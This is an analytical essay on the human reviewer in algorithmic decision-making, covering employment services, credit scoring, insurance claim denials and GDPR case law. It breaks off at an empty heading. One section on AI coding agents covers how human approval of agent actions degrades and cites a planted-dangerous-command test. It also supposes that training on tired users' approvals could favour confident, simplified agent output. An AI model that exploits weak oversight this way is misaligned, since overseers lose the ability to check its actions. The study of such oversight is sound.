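# The human in the loop in algorithmic decisions: an unclear role and its disputed power over outcomes

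## Who decides when an algorithm recommends

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks use it to judge credit applications, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employment services use it to work out who should get help. Some of these systems act alone, but in many others a member of staff approves or changes the software's recommendation before it takes effect. This person is usually called the "human in the loop". Governments and companies often present the arrangement as a safeguard because someone is there to notice if the software gets a case wrong. Whether that person does notice depends on what they can see and are free to do, which the term doesn't specify.

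### From a file to a decision

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) sets out the steps a jobseeker's case goes through when an algorithm makes a recommendation, drawing on studies of employment services, including Austria's. An invented example is Marta, a 47-year-old bookkeeper who has been out of work for eight months.

The employment office first records Marta's features, which include her age, gender, past jobs, and care duties (her mother depends on her). An algorithm uses these features to predict a score, say a 22 per cent chance that she will find work within three months. A rule then converts the score into a recommendation. Suppose the office pays for training courses only when the score is above 30 per cent, because it believes a course does little for people with lower chances. The recommendation for Marta is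 then "no course". Her adviser reads the score and the recommendation and makes the final decision. That decision and Marta's circumstances lead to the outcome, which is whether she has a job three months later.

The 22 per cent score is a prediction, which can be accurate or inaccurate, but the 30 per cent threshold that turns it into a recommendation is a policy, and this step is easy to miss. An office with other aims could treat the same low score as a reason to put Marta at the front of the queue. An adviser who dislikes the recommendation may therefore disagree about Marta's chances, or may think that people with poor chances need the course most, and the adviser's click on the screen would look the same in either case.

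The adviser also has information that the algorithm lacks. Marta mentions that her mother moved into a nursing home last week, and that her old employer would take her back if she learned its new payroll software. Her file does not yet include the move, and the form has no box for the employer's offer. Such knowledge is the main reason for having a person there. *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), found that bank staff bypass the automated system when it cannot process certain data about a customer's life. The researchers think a fully automated process would most likely have got these cases wrong, but they base this on interviews and other qualitative material and did not compare the results of loans decided each way.

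The software could flag difficult cases itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends this for welfare claims in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In its example, the system should alert a person when income records conflict with what a claimant declares, and hand the case over if necessary. The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will do so. The system would probably miss Marta's case, because an out-of-date entry about care duties looks exactly like a current one.

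During the conversation, the adviser also notices Marta's accent and clothes, and perhaps guesses at her background. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that a reviewer may use unrecorded information, knowingly or not, and that it can include characteristics, such as race, that the algorithm may not process. The same conversation that lets the adviser correct an outdated record can therefore also introduce prejudice based on details the record omits.

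### The adviser and the people who chose the algorithm

Marta's adviser is the reviewer, the person who sees the recommendation on a case and makes or approves the final decision. A separate commissioning body decided that the office would use an algorithm, picked this one, and set its aims. Depending on the organisation, that body may be politicians, regulators or managers. Tschiatschek and colleagues call the reviewer the "practical" decision-maker and the commissioning body the "strategic" one.

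The person who introduces a system can also be the one who uses it, as the owner of a small firm might buy a hiring tool and then sift applications with it. Larger organisations divide the work. Managers introduce a system for loan applications or college admissions, and their staff process the applications. Züger and colleagues describe a bank with the board of directors at one end and the front-desk adviser at the other. There are also usually many reviewers. An employment service may have a single set of aims but many advisers, each dealing with the jobseekers of one district.

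Economists have long studied this kind of relationship as the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own priorities and information. The algorithm changes one aspect of the relationship by giving the commissioning body a say in every case through the recommendation, including cases it will never hear about. The reviewer still makes the final decision.

The two also tend to focus on different things. A commissioning body often has aims about groups, such as lower overall unemployment or equal access to training for men and women. One way to make the second aim exact is demographic parity, a fairness measure that holds when groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates.

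- If 200 men and 100 women apply, and the office funds 60 men and 30 women, both rates are 30 per cent and parity holds.
- If the office funds 60 men and 20 women, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent and parity fails.

Parity is a property of the totals, so no single file can satisfy or break it. It does not measure whether the courses went to the women who stood to gain most. In the second case, funding Marta would raise the women's rate from 20 to 21 per cent, but her adviser, who has only Marta's file open, may not know the rate or that the commissioning body cares about it. Tschiatschek and colleagues use demographic parity as a simple stand-in for social aims in general when they model the combined effect of reviewers' changes.

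### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

"Human in the loop" does not reliably identify Marta's adviser. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition, which requires only human input in the decision process "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. The criticism is fair, because people use the phrase for quite different jobs.

In computer science, "human in the loop" mostly refers to training. A person labels the examples from which a model learns, or corrects its output so that a later version does better. In one method, active learning, the system repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about for an annotator to label. Such an annotator might influence Marta's score without ever hearing of her. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this annotator with a manager who can, in theory, override an algorithm's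 hiring recommendation. The same term covers both, and they find the whole vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous".

A well-known classification of human roles in systems already in use comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons by the part a person plays. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select a target and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do so by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can do so without any human input or interaction.

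Baum and Laux distinguish a person "in" the loop from a person "on" the loop by asking what happens if that person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the process yields no decision until they contribute, whereas with a person on the loop, it runs by default unless they stop or redirect it. Suppose Marta's refusal letter goes out only once her adviser has signed it. The adviser is then in the loop. If the letter instead goes out on Friday unless the adviser objects, the adviser is on the loop, though the screen, the score and the adviser may all be the same. If the adviser is off sick that week, Marta waits under the first arrangement and gets a refusal under the second. This difference suggests that Baum and Laux are right to regard the move from approval to veto as a change of kind, although an influential scale of automation treats it as one more step, from level five to level six.

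The test cannot show whether the human exercises judgment. An adviser who signs forty letters in a morning without opening a file is still in the loop by this definition, since no letter would go out without a signature. Human Rights Watch had already faced the same problem with supervisors, and it classed a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop.

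The positions are not mutually exclusive either. The office may need Marta's adviser to sign every letter and also expect the adviser to raise the alarm if the algorithm starts to fail systematically. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because someone whose work keeps a process running may lose the distance needed to criticise it. The two roles also involve different powers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines oversight as including the ability to override, suspend or disregard an automated output. An adviser who may override the recommendation for Marta may well lack the authority to halt the system for everyone else.

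Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. They trace it to control engineering, where sensors on a remote machine send information to an operator, whose instructions travel back to the machine. A decision about Marta has no such return path, because the data come from many places and the result goes to her. They accept that feedback used to improve a model forms a loop, but it is part of learning and was not designed to provide oversight. The everyday sense of the phrase adds to the confusion, since keeping a friend "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to act. Züger and colleagues instead place the term's origin in machine learning. Wilson and colleagues advise asking first whether a speaker means training or decision-making, and then what effect the human has. This is good advice, but the phrase is now well established in official documents,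 and their readers need to know what it means in each one.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a footnote to define a human in the loop narrowly, as "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Its definition of "on the loop" is wider than the weapons usage because it covers intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring once it runs. A "human in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social effects, and decides whether and when to use it and how much discretion to leave to staff. By these definitions, Marta's adviser is in the loop and the head of the employment service is in command.

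Züger and colleagues overstate this footnote when they present it as a recommendation against having a human in the loop. They leave out the words "in many cases", and the European Commission names the approach as one way an organisation may achieve oversight.

Their own, better objection to the narrow definition is that, by focusing on a single decision, it misses people who affect a system's decisions long before or long after it reaches a case. They propose using "human in the loop" for everyone whose role, at any point in the system's life, significantly affects the quality of its decisions. Significance depends on how close the contribution is to the decision and how much the person can influence it, though they admit that the threshold is open to debate. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also defines the loop broadly, including those who define requirements,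 train models and evaluate them, along with those who hold the final power to override. Tschiatschek and colleagues take a position between the narrow and broad definitions, counting both the reviewer and the commissioning body as humans in the loop.

Marta's case gives the broad definition some support. Whoever set the threshold at 30 per cent arguably had more to do with her refusal than the adviser who signed it, and the narrow definition leaves that person out. But people design and train every such system, so under the broad definition almost any of them could satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, even if nobody looked at Marta's file. The narrow definition works better for asking what one identifiable person can do about one decision, provided that the analysis also considers the people who designed the system and set its threshold.

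### A "blurry" position

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe being a human in the loop as a "blurry and not clearly defined position", with expectations that differ and change. They suspect that the reviewer has too much power in one sense, because he or she can shift results away from what the commissioning body intended, yet struggles to use it. They see a dilemma here, since giving the reviewer more power may prevent bias or discrimination but makes responsibility harder to assign.

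If Marta's adviser can only sign what the algorithm recommends, Marta loses her place on the course because of an old entry about her mother, and the fault lies fairly clearly with the office and its system. If the adviser can overrule the algorithm, Marta gets her place. But the adviser can then also refuse training to the next jobseeker, whom the algorithm had recommended for it and who then stays out of work for a year. Fault is harder to assign in that case, because the office can argue that its system was right and the adviser can argue that the office asked for judgement.

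## What the reviewer is expected to do

An office can ask its advisers for judgement without telling them what the judgement is for. Marta's adviser may be there to catch mistakes in her file, to explain the refusal to her in person, or only so that the letter carries a person's name. These jobs need different powers. An adviser needs the power to change a decision in order to correct it, but not to explain it.

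### Nine roles and a tenth

*Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they put a person into an algorithmic decision. The professors complain that lawmakers rarely say which role they want the person to fill. They don't present the list as complete, and they note that one person often fills several roles at once.

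In the *corrective* role, the person makes the decisions more accurate or fairer. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, MIDAS, handle fraud cases with no staff involved at any stage. MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that often went unread. If no answer came, it began taking money from the claimants' wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a member of staff had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong, which is much better but still very poor. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

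The reviewer is also expected to correct recommendations that would suit most people but not the person concerned. Software that estimates the risk of an operation, for example, may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse it. Reviewers are expected to correct bias too. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men, and Crootof and colleagues think this may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado wanted a person to verify its matches.

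In the *resilience* role, the person takes over when the machine fails, as a pilot does after the autopilot has put the plane into a dive. In the *friction* role, the person is there to slow the process down. For example, regulators worried about high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second, could require someone to approve each trade.

The *justificatory* role is to give reasons. A prisoner denied parole needs to know why, if only to decide whether to contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. The *dignitary* role rests on the idea that letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats that person as an object. On this view, a judge should perhaps keep a central part in sentencing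 even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better. This reason for keeping a human involved does not apply to an air defence system that intercepts missiles, because its targets are not people.

A person in the *accountability* role answers for the result. Some medical software, for example, only gives a doctor information, and the doctor still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Crootof and colleagues regard this as legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. But an employer can also give the role to someone who has none of these.

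The *stand-in* role is to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Suppose a newspaper criticises the algorithm at Marta's employment office, and the minister replies that an adviser signs every letter. The signature serves this purpose whether or not the adviser reads the file. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

The *warm body* role exists to protect a job. A law might keep drivers in automated lorries, even if this made deliveries more expensive or the roads more dangerous. Finally, someone in the *interface* role connects the public to the system. A tax adviser, for example, enters a client's details into specialist software and explains the result in plain language.

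Züger and colleagues propose a tenth role, special case handling, based on their study of German lending. One bank adviser told them about a couple in which the husband had taken severance pay shortly before retirement. The money would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the rating system could only register that he had no income. In such cases staff can bypass the system and assess the application by hand. This is close to the example of the Jehovah's Witness and may not need a separate name. But the doctor in that example adjusts a usable estimate, whereas the bank adviser has to recognise that the system cannot represent the case at all, and needs the bank's permission to bypass it.

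### Where the roles conflict

Suppose Marta's office receives 1,000 applications for training a day and buys an algorithm that sorts them in a minute. If an adviser must then spend six minutes reading each file, the office needs 100 hours of advisers' time every day, or twelve to thirteen people working on this full-time. It can pay them and lose much of the saving it bought the software for, or it can let advisers spend less time on each file, which is likely to happen anyway once a queue forms.

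Case-by-case correction also undermines consistency. Two jobseekers have identical records and both score 28, just under the office's threshold of 30. One adviser approves the course because the jobseeker has a sick parent. Another, who reads the rules more strictly, refuses. Either decision may be defensible, but the office bought the algorithm partly so that people with the same record would get the same answer. Crootof and colleagues want room for individual circumstances, but warn that if tailoring becomes the default, the office loses both the fairness of treating like cases alike and the efficiency of a general rule. It may also lose accuracy if the advisers add mistakes of their own.

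Some conflicts between roles stay hidden because people use one role to justify another. Professionals who fear for their jobs, for example, have good reason to say that the machine needs checking, and they may well be right. But if the only aim were to catch errors, a better algorithm might do it at lower cost, and people tend not to discuss that option when their unspoken aim is to keep the job. Crootof and colleagues would rather people argued about jobs openly.

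Crootof and colleagues also show why a vague instruction to "review" decisions is inadequate. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons needs some insight into how the machine reached its output but not the power to alter it, and one whose function is to absorb blame needs neither. The researchers advise lawmakers to name the role or require the companies that build and use these systems to do so. Companies will presumably be reluctant to state that a reviewer is there to take the blame, so the researchers suggest lighter regulation for those that define the role well and penalties for those that refuse or mislead.

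### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers used to draw up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. The entries are mostly true. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer round one, while software can fail when a situation differs slightly from those it was built for. But software doesn't get tired, and it treats the thousandth file the same way as the first. Crootof and colleagues use "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of concluding that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both and no new weaknesses.

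Review can add more mistakes than it removes, even when the reviewer seems competent. Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes but wrongly changes 8 per cent of the 900 good recommendations. The reviewer removes 50 mistakes and adds 72, so the total rises from 100 to 122. Review reduces mistakes only if the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough. Because good ones usually far outnumber bad ones, even a low rate of wrong changes can outweigh the corrections.

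The calculation treats the reviewer's abilities as fixed, but automation changes them. Someone who used to do a task now watches a machine do it, and people are poor at staying alert for rare events. Their skills also fade from lack of practice. They may develop automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. At some point the machine also has to hand over to the person, which takes time. American road safety officials found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched off less than a second before impact. Nobody can deal with debris on the road in under a second after a period of inattention, even though a person may well handle it better than software in other circumstances.

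The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain shows how badly the handover can go within a crew. The ship's new navigation system kept making errors, so the captain put it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong one. Ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

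None of this proves that people should stay out of the loop. For a time, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have learned to consider the whole arrangement, including training, displays and working conditions. The nuclear industry did so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where faulty instruments had shown an open valve as closed. An employment office's mistakes are harder to notice than a meltdown. Marta's office might never learn that she would have found work if she had taken the course.

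### Consumer credit: green, yellow and red

The German banks that Züger and colleagues studied give their reviewers unusually definite instructions. The researchers read the literature, held a roundtable with 13 experts, and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The other nine included debt counsellors and people from the credit agency Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The researchers used these sources to build a model of who and what affects a decision on a consumer loan of up to about one million euros.

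A customer applies for a loan online or at a branch. The bank's software combines the bank's own data, such as income, spending and account history, with a credit score from an outside agency, usually Schufa. It then applies rules set by the bank's management and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. If the result is unclear, the light is yellow and the application goes to a risk analyst, who looks at additional criteria and decides largely independently of the software.

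The yellow light is a working example of a system that flags uncertain cases for human help. Züger and colleagues count it as resilience, though this stretches the term, because nothing has broken down when the light turns yellow. They recommend the arrangement for other fields with complicated cases. But it would miss the man with the severance pay, much as an automatic alert would miss Marta's out-of-date record. He would probably have got a red light, since the software classed him as having no income and registered no uncertainty about it.

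The adviser's discretion can also hurt the customer. One interviewee described a credit department that turned down a business whose figures looked fine because an earlier borrower from the same sector had defaulted. Several people praised experience, and a financial researcher had heard of a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling about it. Such a feeling may come from long experience with borrowers or from dislike of the applicant, who has no way to find out which.

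Whether staff follow the light depends partly on how the bank treats them. Züger and colleagues expect staff to be more cautious if bonuses or promotion depend on accurate forecasts than if they depend on the volume of lending. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to go against the software, because following it is easier to defend. The researchers also found that many staff misunderstood the software. Advisers called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of fixed rules. A reviewer who thinks the system has learned from millions of loans may trust it on a point that management never wrote a rule for.

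The study does not show how often any of this happens. It gives no override rates or time per case, and it relies heavily on bank staff, who may be inclined to think their judgement matters. Its best-supported finding is that the instructions cover only part of the job. Much of an adviser's influence comes earlier, from helping customers put their finances into the right boxes. As applications move online, customers do this alone, and Züger and colleagues worry that the applicant will become the only human in the loop.

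### Health insurance: who makes the medical decision

American health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and they generally say that clinicians make the final decision. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that software at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. When they didn't match, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though a patient could still have to pay the bill.

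The doctors were in the loop in that the denials needed their signatures. It is hard to see how they could fill any of the nine roles in 1.2 seconds, except stand-in or taker of blame. A lawsuit over the tool continues. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna plans asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

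The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff. The story appears in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a September 2026 article by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who is now a prominent critic of the industry.

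Potter also writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average rather than to each patient, an employee who often disagreed with the prediction would have struggled to meet it. If the account is right, naviHealth assessed its staff on how closely they followed the tool, which would have discouraged them from correcting it.

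UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has yet ruled on this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The legal question is therefore whether it kept that promise, and the plaintiffs don't have to show that an algorithm may never be used for these decisions.

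In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the aims of nH Predict, including whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care patients get, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to hand over the source code and data. These priorities are sensible, because what happens to employees who disagree with the software is better evidence of whether a reviewer really decides than how the software calculates.

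The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed against these denials, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time. Patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower than the 90 per cent that many people online claim. Still, it is a bad sign for the original review that so many of the appealed denials were overturned.

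A trial is at least a year away. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

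California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. A tool also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds is unlikely to have met these duties, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to prove that the doctor had not considered the file. The law might not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because he had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private form of the federal insurance for older people, and Tunheim's ruling shows that federal law can readily displace state rules for such plans.

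### Software agents: approving one step after another

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, without instructions for each one. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

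Unlike a bank adviser, who reviews other people's loans, the user of an AI agent reviews work that he or she wants done, often while doing something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how much this dual role demands. At each prompt, the user would have to judge the step as an expert, foresee what it might damage, and remember how it fits into a plan that the agent may have since changed. Meanwhile, the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

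Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues see a further danger with AI agents, because developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careless approval even easier.

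The evidence for these claims varies in strength. There is good reason to think that people tire during a session. The claim that months of using agents damage a person's critical thinking relies more on older research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of themselves, and early findings such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues reason that the training loop could occur, but they have not observed it.

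Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some figures on tiredness. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most prompts were probably harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence of how careful users were. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also replacing manual approval, so it had a reason to publish unflattering figures about it. Still, a user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to be a dependable safeguard.

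Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. This suggests that people read a plan and form an opinion about it, which they seem not to do with the fortieth command in a row. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, because many of these users may have just wanted something different.

Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from the user. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have used an automated check by default, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that carries out long chains of steps. It calls for human decisions at defined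 points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and would allow fewer approvals for an agent that has proved reliable.

Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer and better-chosen approvals, but they focus more on the person who gives them. They propose that users write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and that the agent present related changes together so that users can judge them as a whole. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice, and give those who miss them a break or more training. They could also have the work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from it. Unlike the friction in the trading example, these measures are meant to make the human think, and they slow the machine only incidentally. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people tend to dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, and that monitoring reviewers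 is a form of workplace surveillance.

One objection they discuss is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent acts on the user's authority, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits can. The first part of this reply is convincing, because a bad search result wastes a few minutes, but a user who learns by approving the wrong command may lose a database.

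### Instructions and incentives

The table compares these three settings with three others in which reviewers see a score. Practice varies by place in employment services, pretrial release and child protection, so those rows show a typical arrangement.

| Setting | What the reviewer is told to do | Time per case | How the reviewer is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment service | Read the score, talk to the jobseeker and decide on support | Part of an appointment | Often by how many jobseekers find work |
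| Pretrial release | Consider the risk score along with the charge and the law, then decide on release or bail | A short hearing, often a few minutes | Informally, by what released defendants go on to do |
| Child protection hotline | Decide whether a report needs investigation, with the score as one piece of evidence | A call and a check of records | By supervisors, and by the public if a child comes to harm |
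| Consumer credit | Approve green, reject red, send yellow to a risk analyst | No fixed time, and experienced analysts are quicker | By bonus and promotion rules, which may favour accurate forecasts or more lending |
| Health insurance claims | Make the medical decision | 1.2 seconds on average in Cigna's batches | At naviHealth, by closeness to the predicted stay, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered |
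| Software agents | Approve or refuse the agent's next step | No fixed time, with dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | Usually by the finished work |

The way an organisation judges its reviewers can lead them to disregard its instructions. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may read about it in the newspaper, while a judge who detains someone who would have come back to court will probably never learn of the mistake. The judge's formal task is to weigh both risks, but only the first puts the judge at personal risk. Hotline staff who decide against an investigation face the same imbalance. A naviHealth employee under the alleged target would have had a reason to follow the software even when a patient plainly needed another week. Of the measures described here, planting errors comes closest to testing the review itself. It works best where someone already knows the right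 answer, which is much easier to arrange for a dangerous command than for a decision about Marta.

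## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

If Marta challenges her refusal, some of her rights under EU law depend on whether her adviser or the software made the decision. The adviser's signature is not enough to show that the adviser made it. Courts in Luxembourg, Amsterdam and Vienna have had to decide how much a person must contribute for a decision to count as that person's own.

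### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

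There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a member of staff to step in.

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. If nobody does, and an exception allows a fully automated decision, someone must be available afterwards for anyone who objects. This gives an office a strong reason to put a person in the loop, because an adviser who signs each refusal might free it from both the ban and the safeguards, though the rest of the GDPR would still apply. In joint guidelines from February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the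 authority and competence to change the decision.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right that people had to claim. If it were only a right, Marta might never claim it, because her refusal letter might not mention an algorithm. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Article 22 is a ban with exceptions, and people don't have to invoke it.

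### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A German bank refused a loan to a customer, whom the courts call OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency Schufa. OQ asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a summary by the law firm TLT, describes Schufa's defence that the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Schufa was right.

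In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, points out that nobody disputed that software alone produced the scores. The hard question was whether a probability could be a decision.

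The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender is a different company and sends the refusal letter. The ruling rests on the finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a score that is too low leads "in almost all cases" to the bank refusing the loan.

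The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If the law counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from Schufa. OQ could demand one from the bank, but banks generally don't know how Schufa reaches its scores.

The CJEU applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no person takes part, and not to the bank's refusal. The work of the bank's staff now matters mainly for determining how strongly they draw on the score. Even if an analyst spent an hour on every application, the score might still count as the decision if the analyst turned down nearly everyone who scored badly.

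The CJEU did not define "strongly" numerically. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60, Schufa's score would almost certainly count as a decision at the first bank and perhaps only as information at the second. Yet Schufa calculates the score the same way for both, and may not know how either bank uses it.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited the reach of this test. In June 2026 it ruled on the case of a man who wanted a credit agency to explain his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score and might have used it to decide whether he could pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had found in his favour because such scores were generally an important factor. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company made any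 decision about him, let alone that the score had shaped it. By the same reasoning, it would not be enough for Marta to show that her office uses scores, because someone would have to establish what effect the score had in her case.

The classification affects how much explanation a person can demand. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a phone company that refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the CJEU held that a bare formula is not enough and that the explanation must make clear how the system used the person's data. If an employee had made the decision, with the check as one minor factor, the customer would not have had this particular right,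 so genuine human review can leave someone with less of an explanation than a fully automated decision would.

### Uber: two reviewers who did not count

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber then closed their accounts. When some of them sued in the Netherlands, Uber replied that its own specialist team in Kraków examined such cases and that at least two employees had to agree. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021.

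In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees involved had, and they had not spoken to the drivers before closing the accounts. A second reviewer adds little when both reviewers look at the same flag and neither has asked the driver for an explanation.

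Uber lost largely because it could not prove what its staff contributed. Placing the burden of proof on Uber fits the GDPR's general rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance. It is also the only workable approach, because a driver in London cannot find out what staff in Kraków did.

### Austria's employment algorithm

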